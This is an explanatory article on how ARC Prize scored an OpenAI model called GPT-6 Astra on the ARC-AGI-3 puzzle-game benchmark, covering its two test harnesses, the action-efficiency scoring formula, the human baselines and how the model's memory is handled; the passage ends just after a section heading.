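# How ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: the provider-neutral protocol and the 62.7% score

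## ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for artificial intelligence, published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the model, 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another. ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player can learn the controls and the goal only by playing.

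The two conditions differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the first one the Standard harness. This minimal interface is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, uses the provider's own features (here OpenAI's) for keeping reasoning and managing long conversations. Both scores were records, but newer models have since passed them. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that by early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter.

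### Who measured the 99.9%

ARC Prize reports both scores in one table, as its own results on the same unpublished games, so they are not competing measurements from ARC Prize and OpenAI.

Readers can easily make the mistake of thinking that OpenAI ran the test that produced the higher score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only that score, 99.9%, and a footnote says that Astra "was run with our responses API harness" without naming the tester. (The Responses API is the interface through which other people's programs use OpenAI's models.) A general note on the same page attributes the GPT results to OpenAI's research environment or its API, so readers may assume that OpenAI did all the testing. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had in fact published its own figures for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The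 summary at the top of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits 62.7% to ARC Prize's "own harness" and 99.9% to OpenAI's. That is fair shorthand for where the memory features come from, but a hurried reader could think it describes who ran the test.

ARC Prize ran both tests, as TNW states in the same summary: "ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra twice." Its official testing policy describes both harnesses as part of how it runs evaluations, and states that no sponsor gets privileged access to the unpublished games. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, with no harness label. Its announcement on X, which Marcus reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gave 63% and 99% in a single line. OpenAI supplied the context-management features, and nothing in its account contradicts these sources.

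The same tester set up both conditions and found a gap of 37 points between them. The argument is therefore about what each condition measures, not whose measurement to trust.

### ARC Prize and its benchmarks

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt leads it as president. It is funded by individuals, foundations and AI companies, including companies whose models it tests. Its testing policy tries to address this conflict of interest. ARC Prize publishes its list of donors, keeps staff with a personal interest in a company out of decisions about that company's results, and promises not to withhold, edit or delay a result at a sponsor's request. Three academics (Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra) review the policy and the general approach. They do not review every result, so their involvement does not guarantee the two Astra scores.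 Outsiders can read the testing code and watch replays of the games.

The series began in 2019, when Chollet released the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how well it performs a particular task. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver has all the evidence from the start. It studies a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

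*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the benchmark, lists the abilities the benchmark is meant to test: exploring to get information that isn't provided, building a model of how the game works, inferring the goal, and planning a route to it while correcting for surprises. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

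ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it presents each benchmark as a measure of how far AI still is from that goal. A score near 100% was therefore bound to attract attention, especially because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", noting that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and a narrow format.

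### What a game looks like

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, which ARC Prize calls a frame. The player takes a single action, and the next frame appears, or a short run of frames if something moves across the screen. Nothing else happens until the player acts again, so reaction speed doesn't matter. There are at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any one cell. Many games use only some of them. A model acts by writing the name of an action, and for a click it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 63 to give the position, according to ARC Prize's documentation for its testing software.

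In the game s5i5, the grid shows coloured mechanisms that grow, shrink and turn, and certain cells work as buttons. (Every game has a four-character code. ARC Prize keeps the informal names private because a name could give the idea away.) Judging by the notes ARC Prize published from Astra's play, at one point a click at (49,18) rotated part of the machinery, a click at (59,11) lengthened the mechanism in colour 14, and a click at (39,4) shortened the one in colour 9. No text on the screen explains this, so a new player has to click on something, watch what changes, and guess both how the parts work and which arrangement of them ends the level. By the eighth level Astra was writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10.

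The model gets hardly any more help than a person does. In the April 2026 version, it is told only that it is playing a game and should win, plus a few words on how to reply.

Levels come in a fixed order. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it (a 1 in 355 chance in the game ls20). Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and the designers required that random play fail to solve them within a million steps. The *ARC-AGI-3* report sets a minimum of six levels per game, although its scoring formula is written for five.

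The designers also tried to remove anything a player could know beforehand. The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things on the screen pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go".

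Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first exposure to it. During development, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and a successful attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

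ARC Prize scores a run by comparing the number of actions the model used on each level with the number people needed, so 62.7% is not the share of games Astra finished.

### Why memory comes into it

GPT-6 Astra, a trained neural network that takes in text and images and produces text, does not remember earlier turns on its own, as a person playing s5i5 would. At each turn, the harness sends the model a request containing everything it is to take into account, and the model returns one reply. For Astra to know on turn 50 what it found out on turn 10, the harness or the provider's service has to supply that information again.

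A model's context window limits how much it can take into account at once. One frame of ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells. ARC Prize published a note from frame 708 of one game, and a full record of every frame up to that point would contain about 2.9 million cell values. The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns that even a simple running record of recent frames "quickly exhausts a model's context budget". Some information must therefore be left out, and selecting it is a large part of what a harness does.

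The two harnesses differ in whether they keep the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Before it answers, a model like Astra produces reasoning that can be much longer than the answer and that outside testers cannot see. For example, Astra might conclude on turn 10 that two shapes must touch, then reply with only a click. Under the Standard harness, it would have to work this out again on turn 11 unless it had also written the conclusion in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness carries the reasoning over, and when the conversation grows long, it replaces the older part with a condensed version.

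The scores also depend on reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The 62.7% score comes from a run at max effort and the 99.9% score from an adapter run at high effort, so the two runs differ in effort as well as in the use of the adapter. The difference in effort makes little difference to the comparison, because the adapter run at max effort still scored 98.6%.

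### Public, Semi-Private and Private games

ARC Prize divides the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 into three sets. Anyone can play and study the 25 games in the Public set, which are meant to show what the benchmark is like. In the April report, the designers called scores on these games "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI". To demonstrate this, they released a program that scores 100% on every Public game by replaying human players' moves.

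Both Astra scores come from the 55 games of the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. ARC Prize does not publish these games, but the harness must send their frames to the provider's computers when the model runs there. Every provider must agree to retain no data, though ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Leakage could have inflated both scores, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between them because the same model played the same games in each condition.

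Another 55 games make up the Private set, which ARC Prize reserves for its public competition and shares with only a few trusted partners. Commercial models do not play them.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. In April it described the unpublished games, including the Semi-Private ones, as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the Public set. In its current testing policy, it calls the Public games harder and expects a model to score higher on the Semi-Private set. The policy gives no reason for the reversal. It is therefore unclear whether a model's score on the 25 Public games is likely to be higher or lower than its official score.

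## How a run becomes a percentage

Both of Astra's scores measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the model's actions with people's, then averages the level scores within each game and the game scores across all games. A level the model never finishes scores zero.

### What counts as an action

An action is one move in the game, such as a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Exploratory moves count the same as winning ones, so a model that clicks on ten things to see what they do has used ten actions. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents that play these games, a player can reset at any time, but the reset counts as an action and restarts only the current level.

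ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* excludes reasoning steps, tool calls and retries from the score because they don't change the game. A model can think for a second or an hour before it clicks and get the same score. The extra thinking does raise the cost of the run, which ARC Prize's leaderboard plots against the score.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report acknowledges that time, computing power and risk are resources too, but it counts only actions, a choice it calls "opinionated". The designers wanted a quantity they could measure in both people and machines, and they wanted to give little credit to a program that tries everything until something works.

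### Where the human numbers come from

ARC Prize tested roughly 500 human players at a centre in San Francisco, though the post that released the data counts 458 rather than 486. Each player attended a 90-minute session, played about nine games, and received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game solved. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. Players had one attempt at each game and could restart their current level but not return to a finished one. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through games with little effort.

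According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the April 2026 post that released the data, people got the same opening prompt as the models, and nobody told them the test was related to AI. The $5 bonus rewarded finishing a game, however many moves it took. The models also have no stated reason to save moves, because OpenAI notes that nobody tells them how their play will be scored.

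ARC Prize's human baseline for a level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another harness for such games, gives the same definition, describing the baseline as the upper-median count among first-time players who completed the level.

People who got stuck on a level have no influence on its baseline. This matters most on late levels, which few people reach. Only two of the 12 people who tried the Public game sp80 completed all six levels, so the baseline for the last level is the action count of the slower of the two. ARC Prize writes that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on most levels, but this understates Astra's performance. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, and on hard levels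 they were a small and probably skilled minority.

### The formula at launch

The scoring section of the *ARC-AGI-3* report sets out the rules with which the benchmark launched in March 2026. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the model used to complete it. The level score S is then

S = min(1, h/a)²

A model that matches the baseline gets 100%. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions because they thought half credit for twice the actions was too generous. They modelled the measure on one from robotics, which scores a robot on whether it reaches its destination and how direct a route it takes.

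In a game with n levels, each level's weight is its number, so the game score E is

E = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The weights make the last level, where a model has to combine everything it has learned, count more than the tutorial level, which it may solve by luck. Scoring each level separately also keeps long levels from dominating the score just because they take more actions. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions across the game, a player who used 10% more on level 6 would add about five to the total, which is more than level 1 takes.

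The total score is the plain average of the game scores. All games count equally, however many levels they have.

According to the report, ARC Prize also planned to save money by stopping a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. Because the levels come in a fixed order, a model that hits the limit on level 3 also loses every later level. With this limit, the slowest possible completion of a level earns about 4%, so a model could never get the 1% in the example above. The current documentation repeats that example and doesn't mention the limit, so it doesn't show whether the limit still applied in September.

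### What changed before September

The rules moved twice in the spring. According to the release notes that ARC Prize (2026) keeps for its testing software, the squaring and the level weights arrived on 9 March, shortly before launch. The more important changes came on 14 April, after outsiders had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the Public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two of them:

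- The human baseline had been the second-best person on each level. It became the median person.
- The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by the second-best person partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a tester could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that a model also gained nothing from playing better than people under that cap.

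With these changes the level score became

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model now reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The software update of the same day added a cap on each game's score, so that bonus points cannot make up for unfinished levels. A model that completes the first k of n levels can score at most (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) on that game. The cap is 10/15, or 66.7%, for a model that completes four of five levels, and 100% for one that completes them all.

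ARC Prize estimated the net effect of the new rules at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. It made that estimate when frontier models scored below 1%, and the rules can raise scores by much more for a model that uses nearly as few actions as people do. For example, if the second-best person needed eight actions on a level and the median person needed ten, a model that used ten would score 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

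But on the hardest levels, the new baseline is often no easier than the old one. When only two or three people complete a level, the median person is also the second-best. Only two or three people completed the final level in five of the 25 Public games, and final levels carry the most weight.

The changelog lists no further scoring change through late November, so the April rules applied to Astra's runs in September.

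### A worked example

In an invented example, a game has six levels, the minimum. The model plays the first three levels well, wastes many moves on the fourth, does somewhat better on the fifth and never solves the sixth.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 2.30 |
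| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 3.20 |
| 6 | 45 | not completed | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total: 21 | | | | 10.50 |

The game score is 10.5 divided by 21, or 50%, although the model completed five of the six levels. It lost 28.6 percentage points on the unsolved level and 14.3 on the slow one, while the bonus on level 2 added only 1.4. If the model had solved level 6 in 45 actions, its score would have been 78.6%.

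Getting stuck early lowers the score far more. A model that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game can score at most 6/21, or 28.6%.

### What 62.7% says about games solved

A model could score 62.7% whether it finished every game or none of them. If it completed every level of all 55 Semi-Private games but used 26% more actions than the baseline on each level, it would score about 62.7%. If every game had six levels and the model failed only the last level of each, it could score at most 71.4%, and extra actions on the earlier levels could lower that to 62.7%.

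Astra presumably lost points both on levels it didn't finish and on levels it finished slowly, but probably more on the unfinished ones. ARC Prize reports an almost binary pattern among frontier models, in which a model that works out how a game functions generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If this also holds under the Standard harness, Astra lost most of the 37 points on levels it did not complete.

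A score of 99.9% is much more informative, because Astra must have completed every level of every game in that run unless some Semi-Private games are far longer than the Public ones. Across 55 games, the missing tenth of a point equals about 5.5 points lost in a single game. *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests a game-playing system on the 25 Public games, reports that they have 183 levels in total, with six to ten per game. Even in a ten-level game, failing only the last level lowers that game's score by 18 points.

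A model can score 100% without matching people on every level. In a six-level game, a model with the maximum score on the first five levels can use about a quarter more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still get 100%. ARC Prize wrote in its April post that a score of 100% means the AI did at least as well as the median on every level, which is not quite right under the 115% cap.

### Fewer actions than people

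ARC Prize also published a comparison of Astra's action counts with the human baseline for one run, in which Astra scored 98.6% at max effort with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures do not apply to the 62.7% result.

The percentage score doesn't reflect most of this advantage. A model that used half the baseline number of actions on a level would score 400% without the cap, but the rules limit it to 115% for the level and 100% for the whole game. A model that only matches people can therefore end up with the same score as one that needs half as many actions.

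The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman play and comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether the AI matches the best human. The percentage cannot measure superhuman play, which is why the separate count of moves is useful. But the comparison to a yes-or-no test goes too far, because the baseline is no longer near the best human on levels that many people complete, and the invented game above earned half marks with one level completed slowly and another unsolved.

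ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, because it thought a machine would need to explore much more. Astra's result went against that expectation. ARC Prize concluded that, by its own measure, the model had "matched and surpassed human parity", meaning parity with the people who completed each level.

### How the average tester did

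Many of the people ARC Prize tested got stuck. In its published results for the 25 Public games, people solved the game in only 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

In s5i5, the game with the growing and turning mechanisms, four of 11 people completed all eight levels. One more completed seven, and the other six completed four or fewer. Even if all 11 had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been at most about 52%. The baseline is a median, so some of the people who complete a level will usually need more moves than that. Real players would therefore score below 52% on average unless their best levels made up for their slow ones.

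OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester scored 48%, based on ARC Prize's gameplay logs, but did not show the calculation. The estimate is plausible given how many plays ended early. It is also consistent with humans solving 100% of the games, since that claim requires only two people to finish each game, while the average includes everyone who got stuck.

OpenAI gave the 48% human estimate alongside its own scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Public games, 13.3% and 38.3%. Astra's scores come from the Semi-Private games, so comparing them with the human estimate is less exact. Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness is nearly 15 points above the average tester. But according to its testing policy, ARC Prize considers the Semi-Private games easier and accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal. Easier games could therefore account for Astra's entire lead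 under the Standard harness, but not for its lead of about 52 points under the Provider Adapter harness.

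## How the Standard harness works

Under the Standard harness, each turn of a game is a separate request to the model, and each usable reply produces one move. ARC Prize publishes the code and explains how to run it in *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. In an outside study, *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) changed one component at a time in the harness's 21 September 2026 version, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the player.

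### What the model receives

Each request opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that is the same for every model and game. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the April version in full. It is five sentences long. It tells the model to win the game and to state the exact action it wants to take, and it explains that the last action in the reply is the one that counts. The final sentence is "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

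By 21 September, the prompt directly told the model to include "any context you want to carry forward" in its reply, along with a move. The April sentence stated only that replies carry over, so a model had to infer that it could use them for notes.

The frame comes next, written as 64 rows of 64 colour codes. If the last move set off an animation, the harness includes up to seven frames, according to *VISTA*. Astra can read images, but the harness doesn't send any. The text also gives the current level, as OpenAI notes, and the request lists the actions available at that moment.

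The action names explain little about what the actions do. ARC Prize's documentation lists them as ACTION1 to ACTION7, plus RESET. The first four correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, ACTION5 has a different use depending on the game, ACTION6 is a click, and ACTION7 is undo. But in the game cd82, ACTION3 rotates a container and ACTION5 dips it in paint. The list of available actions shows when a click is available, but not which of the 4,096 cells respond to one.

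### From reply to move

The model reasons privately and then writes a visible reply, which the harness searches for an action. It accepts two formats. The reply can be ordinary text that contains the name of an available action, or it can be JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with exactly one action in it. A click needs whole numbers from 0 to 63 for x and y. In JSON, a click on the button that rotates the machinery in s5i5 would look like this:

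`{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION6", "x": 49, "y": 18}]}`

If a JSON reply breaks the rules, for instance by listing two actions or clicking at x = 70, the harness asks the model again rather than searching the broken JSON as plain text for an action name. Retries take time and cost money but don't affect the score.

But a run ends if the model keeps giving unusable replies. Two of Lencevicius's runs of cd82 ended after Gemini gave four in a row that were either empty or called a tool that didn't exist. Both runs used a modified harness that summarised old turns, so they don't show how often this happens under the Standard harness.

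After a game over, the game server accepts only RESET and returns an error for any other action, even a well-formed one.

Once the harness has a valid action, it sends the action to ARC Prize's server with a record of the model's output, trimmed to fit within 16 kilobytes. This trimming is separate from the limit on what the model gets back, and a local recording keeps the full replies. The server then returns the next frame or frames, and the loop starts again.

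The loop ends when the model wins or reaches a limit. According to *VISTA*, the official software allows five times the human baseline number of actions per level and 12 hours per game. Lencevicius also found an action budget for each level and a 12-hour clock in the September version, so the action limit from the April report probably still applied when Astra played.

The scoring formula ignores thinking time, but the time limit means that slower replies leave room for fewer moves. In Lencevicius's four counted runs with the Standard harness, Gemini's median time per reply ranged from 51 to 176 seconds, depending on the game. At 176 seconds a reply, 12 hours is enough for about 245 moves. Two of the four runs ended because time ran out.

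### What survives a turn

The next request contains the earlier frames, the model's earlier visible replies (including its moves) and the new frame, all as plain text. It does not include the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns.

Astra still has a record of its clicks and their results, but not of the alternatives it ruled out or its reasons for doing so, unless it wrote them down. OpenAI saw the effect of this loss in GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each action and had to work out the game again every turn.

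The model's notes are whatever it writes in its reply besides the action, and it has no separate notebook. ARC Prize summarises the Standard harness as letting a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This is accurate but incomplete, because the frames and moves also carry over automatically until the record gets too long.

Visible text doubles as memory, so anything that makes a model write more could also change how well it plays. One example is the "analysis mode" that ARC Prize used in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the default tests, so the staff ran it again in this mode to draw out explicit descriptions of what it thought was going on. The official score came from the standard harness and excluded the analysis-mode runs.

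### Rolling truncation

Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This rolling truncation continues for the rest of the game.

The number of frames that fit depends on the length of each frame's text. OpenAI reports that nearly all of the text consists of grids, which its tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model reads) turns into about one token per character. *VISTA* puts a 64-by-64 grid at roughly 4,000 tokens, so the two figures together imply about one character per cell. With a line break after each row, a frame takes about 4,160 characters, so around 42 frames fit.

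Notes and animations reduce the number of turns. The estimates below assume notes of 500 characters and ignore the few words the harness adds around each frame.

| What each turn adds | Characters per turn | Complete turns that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, almost no notes | 4,160 | 42 |
| One frame and a 500-character note | 4,660 | 37 |
| Seven frames and a 500-character note | 29,620 | 5 |

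*VISTA* gives the 175,000 limit in tokens, while OpenAI and Lencevicius give it in characters. The difference is small for OpenAI's models because the grids come to about one token per character.

About 40 turns is short compared with a level. The human baselines for the 25 Public games total 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 per level. At that pace, with one frame per turn, a model will have lost the first half of an average level by the time it reaches the end. An efficient player loses less of the level. With *VISTA*'s own harness, Claude Opus 5.0 completed all eight levels of s5i5 in 254 actions, or about 32 per level. At that pace, most of a level would fit in the window, but little or nothing from the previous level would remain.

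The notes disappear too, because they are part of the turns the harness drops. If Astra writes down on turn 10 what a button does and never mentions it again, the note is gone by about turn 50. To keep the note, Astra has to copy it into a later reply, and copy it again before the harness drops that reply.

Lencevicius tested how much this kind of forgetting matters, using short artificial tasks instead of ARC-AGI-3 games. In each task, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, saw a fact early and needed it later to choose among ten options. By then, truncation had removed the fact from its context window. The model looked the fact up again whenever it could and succeeded in all 200 of those tasks, but it succeeded in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve.

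Lencevicius then added the sentence from ARC Prize's prompt that asks for notes, and success on the tasks without a lookup rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model's notes still contained the fact in only 21.5% of the tasks, but whenever they did, the model used it. Its main difficulty was therefore writing the right thing down in time. Astra is a much stronger model and may be better at choosing what to write, so these percentages don't apply to its games.

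Many facts in ARC-AGI-3 fall between Lencevicius's two cases. A model that has forgotten what a button in s5i5 does can usually click it again to find out. But the click and undoing it both count as actions, so relearning what the button does lowers the model's score. If the model forgets a plan that took a long chain of reasoning, it can't look the plan up.

Truncation also makes each request more expensive. Providers charge less for the opening of a request if it matches the opening of the previous request, since they can reuse stored work. When the harness removes the oldest turn, the opening changes and much of the discount disappears. In Lencevicius's tasks, the discount applied to 94% of GPT-6 Luna's input with the full history and 48% with the truncated window. The truncated runs cost about three to four times as much, although they used fewer tokens.

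### Astra's notes in s5i5

ARC Prize published fragments of Astra's notes on s5i5, the game with the growing and turning mechanisms. It doesn't say which harness Astra was using, but it introduces them as notes that Astra chose to carry forward, which matches its definition of the Standard harness.

The fragments come from frames 219 and 235. By frame 219 Astra was on level 8, the last one.

| Frame | Astra's shorthand | Meaning |
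|---|---|---|
| 219 | `L8:` | This is level 8. |
| 219 | `hub q2 (8↓)` | The hub is in rotation position 2, apparently with the colour-8 mechanism pointing down. |
| 219 | `Lengths: 14=1…` | The colour-14 mechanism has length 1. The published fragment breaks off here. |
| 219 | `extend8 to3` | Lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3. |
| 219 | `retract10 to2` | Then shorten the colour-10 mechanism to 2. |
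| 219 | `shorten8 to1` | Then bring the colour-8 mechanism back to 1. |
| 235 | `9−=(39,4)` | To shorten the colour-9 mechanism, click at x = 39, y = 4. |
| 235 | `rotate=(49,18)` | To rotate, click at x = 49, y = 18. |
| 235 | `14+=(59,11)` | To lengthen the colour-14 mechanism, click at x = 59, y = 11. |

ARC Prize explains what each group of symbols records, but the reading of the arrow is a guess.

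Astra could probably work out the current lengths again from the next frame, so writing them down mainly saves effort. The plan is harder to reconstruct. It lengthens the colour-8 mechanism to 3 and later shortens it to 1, which makes sense only if something has to happen in between. A model that could see only the current arrangement would have to work out this detour again, because the reasoning behind it disappeared when the turn ended.

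The list of buttons protects against truncation. Astra learned what (39,4) does by clicking it, and once that click is more than about 40 turns old, the note is the only record of the result.

A fragment from another game, wa30, records the player's state: `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. The player is at x = 24, y = 20, carries nothing and faces west. The note comes from frame 708, so "Turn 5" must count from a point after the start of the game. The harness has room for about 42 frames, so by then it would have dropped more than 660 earlier ones.

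All of these notes are short, which helps under this harness because Astra has to repeat information to keep it, and every character it writes leaves less room for older turns. But the saving is modest, because a single frame takes up as much room as eight 500-character notes.

### Whether the harness changed before Astra played

OpenAI described the harness on 29 July 2026, and Lencevicius worked from the version of 21 September. Both say it discards the model's hidden reasoning, keeps the visible replies, and drops the oldest turns beyond 175,000 characters. ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't give the limit. But ARC Prize published Astra's scores on 3 September, between those two dates, so these rules applied to Astra's runs unless ARC Prize changed them and then changed them back within eight weeks.

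ARC Prize added the sentence asking for notes to the prompt at some point between the April report and 21 September, so Astra may have played with either version. ARC Prize's description of Astra's run emphasizes notes the model chooses to keep, which fits the newer wording better. The harness carried the visible reply forward under both versions, so the versions differ in how strongly they encourage the model to use it.

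### What "provider-neutral" fixes

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls the Standard harness a "minimal, provider-neutral interface". Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all get the same prompt, text grids, list of actions and rule for dropping old turns. None of them gets its hidden reasoning back. Counting the limit in characters helps keep it equal, because companies' tokenizers split text differently, so the same number of tokens could hold more frames for one model than for another.

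The Standard harness is the current name for a setup that passes frames and moves between the game and the model, without adding tools or game strategies. ARC Prize was referring to this setup in April when it wrote that its official leaderboard would use no harness.

For each new model, ARC Prize writes a short configuration file. According to the policy, it sets three things:

- the name of the model
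- the reasoning levels to test
- the token limits

Token limits can determine whether a model replies at all. Hidden reasoning and visible text can count towards the same limit, so a model that reasons for too long may have no tokens left for its answer. Under the Standard harness, an empty reply would contain neither a move nor a note. Lencevicius got empty replies from Gemini with a modified harness that asked it to summarise old turns. Each summary request allowed 8,192 tokens, and Gemini used them all on reasoning four times in a row, which ended the run. Requests for a move allowed 65,536 tokens.

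By default, the configuration enables no tools, so a model can't run code or search the web. ARC Prize says it excludes web search because queries could leak the Semi-Private games. If a test does allow a tool, ARC Prize promises to declare it in the configuration file. It also tried Astra with a code sandbox, but under a separate harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra couldn't run a small program to simulate s5i5 and search for a solution. It had to simulate the mechanisms in its own reasoning and record anything worth keeping in its notes.

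The rule covers only what ARC Prize supplies. The April report acknowledges that a model could be using its provider's own tools behind the interface, where ARC Prize can't see them.

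## How the Provider Adapter harness works

Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra gets the same frames and chooses from the same moves as under the Standard harness, but it also gets back the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. When the conversation grows too long, the provider's service condenses the older part, which the Standard harness would delete.

### The same turn with the adapter

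Suppose that on turn 11 of s5i5, Astra works out that it must later shorten one mechanism to keep it from blocking another, then clicks without writing a note. With the adapter, it can continue this plan on turn 12 instead of rediscovering the problem.

| What the model can use on a later turn | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent frames and moves | Yes | Yes |
| Its recent visible replies | Yes | Yes |
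| Its recent hidden reasoning | No | Yes |
| Information from turns that no longer fit | Only what it copied into later notes | A condensed version, plus any copied notes |

OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models describes two ways to retain reasoning. In the simpler one, OpenAI's servers store the conversation, and the harness sends only the new frame and the ID of the previous response. OpenAI used this method when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In the other, the servers return the reasoning as an encrypted block without storing anything, and the harness sends the block back on the next turn with the rest of the history.

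ARC Prize probably used encrypted reasoning blocks for Astra's Semi-Private runs, because it requires no-retention agreements, and OpenAI's service returns reasoning in encrypted form under those agreements. The model receives its earlier reasoning whether or not the blocks are encrypted.

GPT-5.6 models use earlier reasoning by default, but only if the request contains the earlier responses or points to them. The Standard harness resends only visible text, so the default has no effect there.

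### Compaction instead of truncation

Retained reasoning takes up space in the context window. In July OpenAI used a limit of 175,000 tokens, enough for about 42 frames if the window held nothing else. If the model also produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, only about 33 turns would fit, and with 5,000 tokens per turn, only 19 would. A harness that retained reasoning but still deleted the oldest turns would therefore lose old frames sooner than the Standard harness does.

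Compaction makes room by condensing older parts of the conversation. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, the developer sets a token threshold. When the conversation crosses it, the service produces an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens, then removes older material. The model continues from the condensed version. This can happen several times in a long game.

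In s5i5, for example, the condensed version can keep the list of what each button does, even if Astra never writes that list in a visible reply. But compaction can also lose information, and the tester can't check what it leaves out.

Once a game reaches the context limit, rolling truncation keeps the context window nearly full for every remaining turn, which OpenAI reports can slightly impair performance. Compaction frees much of the window at once, and it then refills gradually. Between compactions, the beginning of each request stays the same, so the provider's discount for repeated beginnings should cover more of the input than it does with rolling truncation.

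ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't give the threshold it used for compaction.

### Why ARC Prize calls the reasoning opaque

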